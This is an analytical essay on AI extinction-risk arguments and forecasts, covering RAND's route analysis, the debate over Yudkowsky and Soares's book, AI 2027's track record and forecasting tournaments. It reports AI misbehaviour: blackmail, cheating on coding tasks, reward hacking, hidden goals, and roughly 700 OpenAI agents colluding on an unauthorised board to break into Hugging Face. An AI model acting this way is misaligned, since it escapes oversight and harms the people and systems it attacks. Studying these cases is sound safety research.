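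But humanity has to survive every project. If each one independently carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 40 per cent for ten projects and 64 per cent for twenty. Someone who calls AI catastrophe unlikely and someone who calls it likely may therefore agree about the risk of each project and disagree only about how many there will be.

But the risk of each project need not stay at 5 per cent. If developers learn enough from each project to halve the risk of the next, the total stays below 10 per cent no matter how many projects follow. The risk of each project could also rise if later systems are more powerful or if less careful organisations start to build them. If all the developers rely on the same safety method, which either works or doesn't, the total is lower than 40 per cent, but a failure in one project would suggest that the others are at greater risk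 too. On this view, it is especially important to find safety methods that keep working as systems become more powerful, and to limit how many organisations can build such systems.

### Examining the routes one at a time

A researcher who distrusts these guesses might examine each route separately and ask whether it could lead to extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, tried this with an engineer and a mathematician (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, 2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed, and then tried to refute it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

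The team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that even a war using every existing nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors, who might be able to rebuild. They could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate interference with the climate, though either would be immensely difficult to cause and neither could happen by accident. In every case, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to get people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after human society collapsed. Vermeer thinks somebody might plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

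The hypothesis was that no such scenario exists, so a single route that survives scrutiny is enough to cast doubt on it. But failing to exclude a route is almost no evidence of how probable it is. If there are a hundred independent routes that nobody can exclude, and each has a one in a million chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about one in ten thousand. If each has a one in a hundred chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 63 per cent. Sorting routes only into "possible" and "impossible" doesn't distinguish these cases.

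The result for nuclear war has limits too. Ruling out one route is progress, but it leaves the others, including combinations of disasters and any that the team did not think of. The team also counted only the death of every human, so the result does not cover a war that left a few survivors in permanent ruin, which would still be an existential catastrophe. Vermeer does not recommend halting AI development over such an uncertain danger, because people care a great deal about AI's benefits. That is a judgment about the value of those benefits, which the analysis of the three routes neither supports nor undermines.

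The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected that the study assumes an AI would act quickly. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the group argues that once people have permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it needed, and that history shows that killing a population one already rules takes little technology. If this is right, the obstacles that the team found for each route matter much less than whether people lose control. The routes would also share a cause, so their total probability can't exceed the probability of losing control to an AI that then aims to kill everyone. The group's argument does not show how likely that is.

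In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) combine chains and lists more carefully. They separate four kinds of starting point: an AI that pursues the wrong goals, people who misuse one, organisations that fail, and competition that leads to unsafe use. They trace a path from each, through wider damage and failed attempts to stop it, to a worldwide catastrophe and then a failure to recover. They also describe a slower path without a sudden disaster, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. They argue that every step needs its own argument, so evidence that AI can cause serious harm is not evidence that the harm would spread or be permanent. Blocking a necessary step makes that path safer, but judging the overall risk also requires looking at the other paths and the weaknesses they share.

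Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, and they decline to multiply factors such as capability and autonomy together in a universal formula, because different factors matter on different paths. Their method therefore can't show whether the danger is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, but it makes it harder to present evidence for one step as evidence for a whole scenario.

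## What would count as a test of a scenario

If every step of a scenario needs its own argument, people also need to know what observation would count against each step. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made this demand famous, proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934) that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. However many white swans people count, they can't refute "There is a black swan somewhere", because the black one may be somewhere else. A forecast without a deadline, such as "A crop blight will one day destroy civilisation", has the same defect, because the blight may still be to come.

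However, scientists don't give up a theory at the first contrary result. Masley (2026), in *AI safety “isn’t scientific” but that doesn’t matter much*, gives the example of Newton's first law, by which an object keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it. If an object in an experiment changed speed for no visible reason, a physicist would rightly suspect a hidden force before doubting Newton. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the 1840s, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, looked where that planet should be, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they looked for another planet, but there wasn't one. Only Einstein's theory of gravity explained the discrepancy. Rescuing a theory with an extra assumption is therefore respectable as long as people can check that assumption.

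### Predicting what nobody knows yet

Popper also argued, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, since anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. This argument applies to the parts of history that depend on such discoveries, and Popper did not rule out all social forecasts. An economist can still predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong.

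Extinction through a technology that doesn't exist yet looks like the sort of event Popper had in mind. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi similarly argues that there is no rational basis for worrying that a machine will build a machine smarter than people, because nobody can say what it would have to do to build one. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the only fact about AI her argument uses is that the technology doesn't exist yet. It would also rule out concern about any other future invention, as well as economists' growth forecasts, which assume inventions that nobody has made. Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

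Häggström is right that the argument proves too much. His other example, the letter about atomic weapons that Einstein and Szilard sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, supports his case less well. By then chemists had split uranium, and physicists had detected the spare neutrons that a chain reaction needs. Szilard's scenario had therefore passed an early test, and the same letter in 1933 would have had much less evidence behind it.

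Popper's point still matters for AI, because whether an advanced system would threaten people depends on how it works and on what researchers learn about controlling it. Confident pessimists and confident optimists both have to predict whether researchers will learn enough, which is a forecast of future knowledge.

### Never, too late, or now

People use the word "untestable" for very different kinds of claims. Some fit every possible observation, such as the claim that AI systems are hostile and hide it so perfectly that no experiment could reveal it. Others can be tested, but too late for the result to be useful. In the blight story, the only direct test of whether survivors can rebuild would require the war to happen and several centuries to pass, and a government has to decide how much grain to store before then.

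Often, though, people can test part of a scenario now. If a plant pathologist found in a greenhouse that one fungus can infect both wheat and rice, the first event of the blight story would become more believable, but the export ban, the war and the failed recovery would remain as uncertain.

Nuclear winter is a real case of this kind. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues calculated that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block so much sunlight that crops would freeze in summer. Nobody can test the whole theory without a nuclear war, but one part of it can be studied separately: the smoke has to rise above the rain that would wash it out. There was a chance to study this in January 1991, when Iraq was occupying Kuwait and threatening to set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan warned that the smoke could rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South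 Asia. He compared the possible effect to that of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which gave parts of Europe and North America a year without a summer. The physicist Fred Singer, who debated him on American television, expected the smoke to rise about 3,000 feet and be washed out by rain within days.

Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight. That spring the atmospheric scientists Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew through the smoke, and published their results in *Science* in 1992. In parts of the Gulf the smoke absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sun's radiation. But there was less smoke than expected, it was less black, and it did not rise very high or stay in the air for long. Hobbs and Radke concluded that the effect on the world's climate was probably insignificant. Sagan later acknowledged that little of the smoke had reached the stratosphere and that Asia had been spared. Singer was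 right about the outcome, though the smoke rose several times as high as he had said.

Sagan's warning about Kuwait was wrong. How much this counts against nuclear winter depends on how closely the oil fires resembled burning cities. At the rate Hobbs and Radke measured, about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, the hundreds of separate fires would have produced roughly 0.8 million tonnes over eight months. Later models of a war between India and Pakistan assume that whole cities on fire would send up about 5 million tonnes within days. Defenders of the theory can fairly say that smoke that stayed low is no evidence of how smoke behaves higher up, though critics can fairly reply that Sagan treated the oil fires as comparable before he knew the result.

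Forest fires have since tested the step that the oil fires could not. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that smoke from Canadian wildfires had entered the stratosphere at 12 kilometres and climbed to 23 within two months, because sunlight heated the soot and the warm air rose. Satellites could detect the smoke for more than eight months, though it disappeared faster than a standard model predicted. Scientists could therefore confirm without a nuclear war that smoke rises further once it gets high enough. It is still uncertain how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise high enough for this to happen.

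### The charge against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Critics say that no part of the best-known argument for extinction by AI can be tested in this way. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would acquire strange goals and kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the argument is closer to theology than to science. They have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they note at the start, critics say their work will destroy the world.

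They complain that the book offers parables in place of evidence. The chapter on why AI would develop strange goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary company and its AI, Mink, but in their view almost no research on real systems. One of the book's three parts is a story about an AI called Sable. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily developers would make them friendly, and have always said that their theory fit whatever happened.

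The book says that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would apply to a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should think so without specific evidence.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI with good goals behaves well in 99 tests out of 100, and an AI that is hiding bad goals behaves well in 95. Someone who thinks the two equally likely should lower the probability of hidden bad goals only from 50 to 49 per cent after one good result, but raise it to 83 per cent after one bad result. In this example, a good result is weak evidence, as the book says. But if bad behaviour is evidence for hidden bad goals, good behaviour must be at least some evidence against them, and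 this evidence accumulates. After 100 independent good results, the probability of hidden bad goals is below 2 per cent.

Everyday uses of AI are not independent tests of whether it has bad goals, because a system that had a reason to hide its goals from one user would have the same reason to hide them from the next. Barnett and colleagues can point to the millions of people who use AI every day without catching it in a plot to kill them, but a million harmless conversations may provide little more evidence than one. An experiment in which bad goals would be hard to hide provides much stronger evidence.

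Barnett and colleagues' own case also has a tension. They say that the theory would "most naturally predict" AI systems caught plotting, and that people rarely if ever catch them. If so, the theory made a prediction that failed, which is a different fault from being unfalsifiable. Their alternative is also very flexible. An online appendix to the book lists real misbehaviour as evidence of "alien drives", including a model that blackmailed someone, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of it is distinctly human. But people lie, cheat, threaten and flatter, so hardly any misbehaviour by a chatbot would count against a theory of "human drives". A fair comparison would require each side to name in advance some behaviour that it expects and the other does not.

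Several readers on the EA Forum objected that logical arguments are evidence too. One wrote that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence now proves little. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a future AI could too. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the argument only because no one has observed the final event. But a valid argument supports its conclusion only as strongly as the evidence supports all its premises together. Logic alone can't establish that training gives systems lasting goals, or that those goals survive as systems become more powerful.

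The two sides also disagree about how closely training controls its results, which researchers can investigate now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which produced a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted from natural selection. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which holds much less information than a brain, while training adjusts every connection in a network and so controls the result more closely. A commenter replied that developers make all those adjustments with a simple scoring rule and update method, either of which would fit easily into DNA. Researchers can train networks towards known goals and compare the results with those goals, though only on systems much weaker than the ones in the book.

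### Ice cubes and chess games

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the demand for early predictions by arguing that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though no physicist can say where each molecule will go. Similarly, predicting that a strong chess program will beat an amateur is easier than predicting its moves. On this view, they can know that superintelligence would kill everyone without knowing when it will arrive or what AI will be like in 2026.

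Physicists can explain why endpoints in physics are predictable. If 100 gas molecules move freely in a box, the chance that all of them are in the left half at a given moment is (½)¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. In nearly all possible arrangements, the molecules are spread fairly evenly through the box, and their motion doesn't favour the exceptions. A glass of water has some 10²⁵ molecules, so the exceptions are far rarer. The forecast that an ice cube in the glass will melt also assumes that nobody interferes, for instance by putting the glass in a freezer, and it is supported by the many ice cubes people have watched melt.

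The case for extinction has something resembling the first condition. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of the goals that could make an AI appear friendly would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them hard. But the share of possible goals that are dangerous gives the probability of disaster only if training picks among them more or less at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but newspapers are readable because editors choose the strings. Developers also select among goals, so the risk depends on how reliably their methods pick out the few acceptable ones.

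Designers sometimes fail to reward the behaviour they want, even in very simple systems. A commenter on the EA Forum cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but forgot to penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles. Such cases show that training can select for what the reward measures instead of what the designer wanted. They don't show that the mismatch is always large or that designers can't correct it. These researchers could correct it by changing the reward.

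Chess is a better comparison, though it applies to only part of the argument. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent. That figure rests on a vast record of games with fixed rules, between players who by definition want opposite results. The comparison suggests that if an AI far more capable than humanity wanted something incompatible with human survival, humanity would lose, even though people would start with control of nearly all the resources. But the comparison assumes a conflict, so the rest of the argument has to establish whether AI and humanity would be in conflict at all.

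The endpoint also depends on whether people can intervene before it is reached. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through a long middle range, in which systems can resist control in some circumstances but can't conquer the world. They put Microsoft in that range today. During that period people could find and correct faults, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once mature, however slowly they grow. Slow growth would still matter if what the keepers learned from young dragons remained true of adults. Developers can gather evidence on this with each new generation of AI by checking whether corrections that worked on the last one still work.

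### A scenario with dates

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, which makes the kind of early predictions that Barnett and colleagues find missing from the book. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI takes over all of the company's programming and then becomes superintelligent. In the "race" ending, AI kills humanity, and in the alternative "slowdown" ending, people keep control. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for accuracy and made the story concrete and quantitative because claims about the future are often too vague. They later added that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

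The group graded itself after ten months. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The average conceals wide differences:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of repairing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
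| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The software score was 72 per cent when the scenario appeared, so it rose 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The 65 per cent figure is an average across categories. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but the group considers this a worse measure because nearly half of those predictions concern computing power. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to January 2027 would stretch to about 32, so the final acceleration would begin in late 2027 instead of January.

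Other graders also had to make choices that affected the result. The scenario predicted that a system would score 65 per cent on a test of computer use in August 2025, and one scored 62 per cent in late September. *Checking in on AI-2027* calls this prediction "remarkably accurate". But August was only four months after the scenario was published, so a one-month delay is a quarter of the forecast period. In April 2026 *AI 2027 tracker* counted 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The success rate is 51 per cent of all the predictions, or 87 per cent of the 31 with a clear verdict.

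Grading the scenario fairly also requires comparing it with other forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents made some of the same mistakes. They expected the software score to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached 81, and they forecast only about half of the leading AI companies' actual combined revenue. Over a longer period the scenario compares well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over 18 months superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff had worked on the timeline forecast and expected slower progress, found the scenario farfetched in 2025, but a year later it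 found many of the predictions "scarily close" to reality.

#### The timeline model

The scenario came with a mathematical model of when AI would be able to do all of a company's programming, and this has fared worse than the story. In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. The model tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is only

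5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + ... = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

So this version reaches unlimited ability within 50 months wherever it starts. If AI needs ten doublings to reach some target, it gets there in about 33 months. If it starts a thousand times further back and needs twenty, it takes about 44 months, only 11 more. With steady doublings every five months, starting that much further back would add 50 months. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doublings keep getting faster, and titotal argued that there was little evidence for it. AI Futures Project also admits that a graph it had shared showed the wrong curve. Progress up to early 2026 was 66 per cent as fast as on that graph, but 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of the model that reaches full automation in March 2027.

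Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, sees such models as an old way of making prophecy look objective. He compares them to *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer simulation in the 1970s to support warnings about overpopulation. Paul Ehrlich had warned that the world would run out of food in that decade, and it did not. The comparison is a good reason to distrust curves that rise steeply because of an assumption. It applies less well to *AI 2027*'s predictions for specific dates, which have been far more accurate than Ehrlich's prediction of famine.

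In November 2026 events moved ahead of part of the scenario. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later.

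The estimate of a doubled pace is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

It's also unclear how much credit the forecasters deserve for getting this right. Lifland and colleagues include people who wrote *AI 2027*, and less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4 per cent. Someone who publishes a fast story and later a slower model has a good chance that one of them will look right.

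#### What early hits show about the ending

The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same story up to the autumn of 2027, so nothing that happens before then can favour one ending over the other. If the scenario's early predictions come true, fast progress becomes more probable, and so does the catastrophe, but only up to a point. Suppose a reader starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and that the early predictions had an 80 per cent chance of coming true if progress is fast and a 20 per cent chance if it is slow.

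| Future | Before the hits | After the hits |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, then catastrophe | 10% | 18% |
| Fast progress, and humanity is safe | 30% | 55% |
| Slow progress | 60% | 27% |

The overall probability of catastrophe nearly doubles, but the probability of catastrophe if progress is fast stays at 25 per cent. More correct predictions of this kind could therefore never raise the overall probability above 25 per cent. A higher estimate would require evidence about what powerful AI systems would do and how people would respond.

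Forecasters may also be worse at predicting the later steps. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo. The scenario's technical forecasts held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering and training runs that cost $100 million. Its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. In *AI 2027*, the endings diverge when a committee decides whether to slow down after signs that the company's AI can't be trusted. A good record of forecasting computing power is little evidence that a forecaster can predict that vote.

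### "None of the required phenomena"

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tested *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares against the record up to the end of November 2025. Both scenarios require AI that keeps improving itself, AI that understands its situation and acts strategically on its own, and lethal faults that people can't correct. El Louadi found no example of any of these in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good first described an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that people should become more sceptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

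The absence of a predicted event counts against a theory only to the extent that the theory led people to expect the event by then. *AI 2027* placed its runaway self-improvement in 2027, so the absence of it in 2025 did not count against the scenario. The book gave no date, and anyone alive to check will always find that the final catastrophe has not happened.

El Louadi's evidence that progress was not accelerating was weak even at the time. One graph shows a smooth line with no sudden upward turn. But El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a standard formula for predicted performance, rather than plotting measured performance. It would have been smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. Another graph shows research spending rising from $52 billion to $250 billion while yearly gains on a test called MMLU fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But by then the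 best systems were close to the test's maximum score of 100, so the gains had to shrink.

The first of the three phenomena looks different a year later. By autumn 2026, AI was substantially speeding up AI research at Anthropic, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. People still run the research, so this is not yet the unaided, open-ended self-improvement that El Louadi was looking for. But El Louadi had also argued that costs were rising just when self-improving AI should have made each advance cheaper, and METR's findings suggest that AI's help had become substantial by autumn 2026.

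A clear case of AI showing strategic behaviour of its own came in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents were trying to get past a common test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to organise, and they were pursuing an aim their developers did not share.

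Nobody has observed a lethal fault that people can't correct. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, though it thinks those models may have passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. So within a year, two of El Louadi's three findings have come to look less convincing. The third is about the scenario's ending, and the new evidence bears on it only indirectly.

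### Who had predicted what

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, a post for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) treat the events of summer 2026 as support for the book's view. They describe swarms of agents that cheated on tasks, acquired resources and chose leaders. These events fit the claim that training produces systems that pursue something other than what their makers intended. But Yudkowsky and Soares did not predict in the book that this would happen in 2026, or at what level of ability, so the book earns less credit than a dated forecast would.

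The general idea was not theirs alone, either. Researchers had long before described systems that exploit a badly designed reward, as in the case of the cyclist. In 2004 another team rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track, and it learned to shuttle back and forth along one straight stretch. Barnett and colleagues themselves named such behaviour among the most plausible future risks of AI, so they can say that the break-in was a larger case of what they had expected.

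They had also predicted that AI would become safer as people observed faults and corrected them. The break-in partly supports this. The agents were strong enough to do damage but too weak to do anything irreversible, and investigators could study the break-in afterwards, as the idea of a long middle range implies. But it also counts against the expectation that people will correct faults, because somebody has to notice them first. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents had begun to break loose inside OpenAI in May, and the company did not disclose this until the end of July.

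The people most worried about AI predicted the speed of progress well. *AI 2027* gave dates and came closer than most forecasts. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) were less specific in *The Problem*, a statement from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. They wrote that they could not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still twenty years away. Almost any rate of progress in 2026 would have been compatible with that.

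Neither side had said in advance what a break-in like July's would mean for the chance of extinction, so each could fit it into its own account. Both could still make such predictions for the next few years. Barnett and colleagues could say how quickly these incidents should become rarer as developers correct them, and what number would change their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares could say which corrections they expect to fail as systems grow stronger, and at roughly what level of ability. If those corrections still worked well beyond that level, it would weaken their main reason for thinking that superintelligence can't be safe, though it wouldn't prove that it is.

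## Whether a probability of extinction means anything

Evidence such as July's break-in can raise or lower someone's estimate of the chance of extinction only if they already had a rough estimate. Many people state their estimate as a percentage. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these percentages. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting past cases, by deducing the answer from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. In their view, none of these works for extinction by AI.

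Counting past cases requires a reference class. People have proposed several for AI, including extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that the problem is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. When Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so, but Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency.

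Deducing a probability requires a theory that fixes the odds. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Some researchers estimate when advanced AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it doesn't show whether people would lose control of such a system.

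The remaining basis for a probability of extinction is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence before taking it seriously. A percentage looks like the result of a measurement, so people tend to trust it more than words, even when it is only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. For example, a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download would harm companies that benefit from such models. The government would owe this justification even if the guess happened to be right.

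### What an asteroid estimate rests on

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how much rarer larger ones are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an impact as powerful as a small atomic bomb happens once a year, and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts eight times rarer. An impact a million times as powerful is six tenfold increases larger, so it should happen about once every 8⁶ years, or 260,000 years. Scientists can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Anyone who doubts the result can check the records, the extrapolation and the physics separately.

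Even a large dataset isn't enough to estimate the probability of extinction without an understanding of the underlying physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the physicist titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the frequency of attacks fell very regularly as they became deadlier. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will kill everyone in the next 50 years. But the attacks in the data differ in size by a factor of about a thousand, and the extrapolation goes ten million times further. If the trend bends slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

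Asteroids also arrive whatever people do, so scientists can estimate the danger if nobody acts and then estimate how much deflection would reduce it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline. AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make it controllable because customers want products that do what they ask. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent is therefore also guessing how hard people will work on safety. To judge a new safety law, a government would need to estimate the risk both with and without it.

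### The persuasion tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament ran in four stages over four months and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

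Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the best exercise of its kind, but they use its results as evidence against the numbers. These are the estimates for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The estimates of an expert near the top of the first row and a superforecaster near the bottom of the second differ by a factor of more than 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. People who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, so their answers probably reflect a general outlook as well as what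 they know about each danger.

Few participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when the forecast was too distant for them to be embarrassed if it proved wrong. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

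People can respond correctly to the same evidence and still disagree, so the disagreement need not come from stubbornness. Suppose one person puts the risk at 10 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent, and both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if the danger is real. The first should then raise their estimate to about 18 per cent and the second to about 0.2 per cent, which still differ by a factor of about 90. Only much stronger evidence would bring their estimates close together, and the tournament could not supply it.

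The format may also have made persuasion harder. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it came. Another commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement, so these experts' median may be higher than that of experts in general.

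#### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and their answers depended on how it asked the question. According to titotal, their median estimate for extinction by AI was 2 per cent when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

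The second version changed both the format and the examples, so the survey doesn't show which change lowered the answers. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it. For the graduates, at least, neither figure can be a settled belief they held before being asked.

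### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the outcomes that occurred. For AI, the figures were:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
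| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

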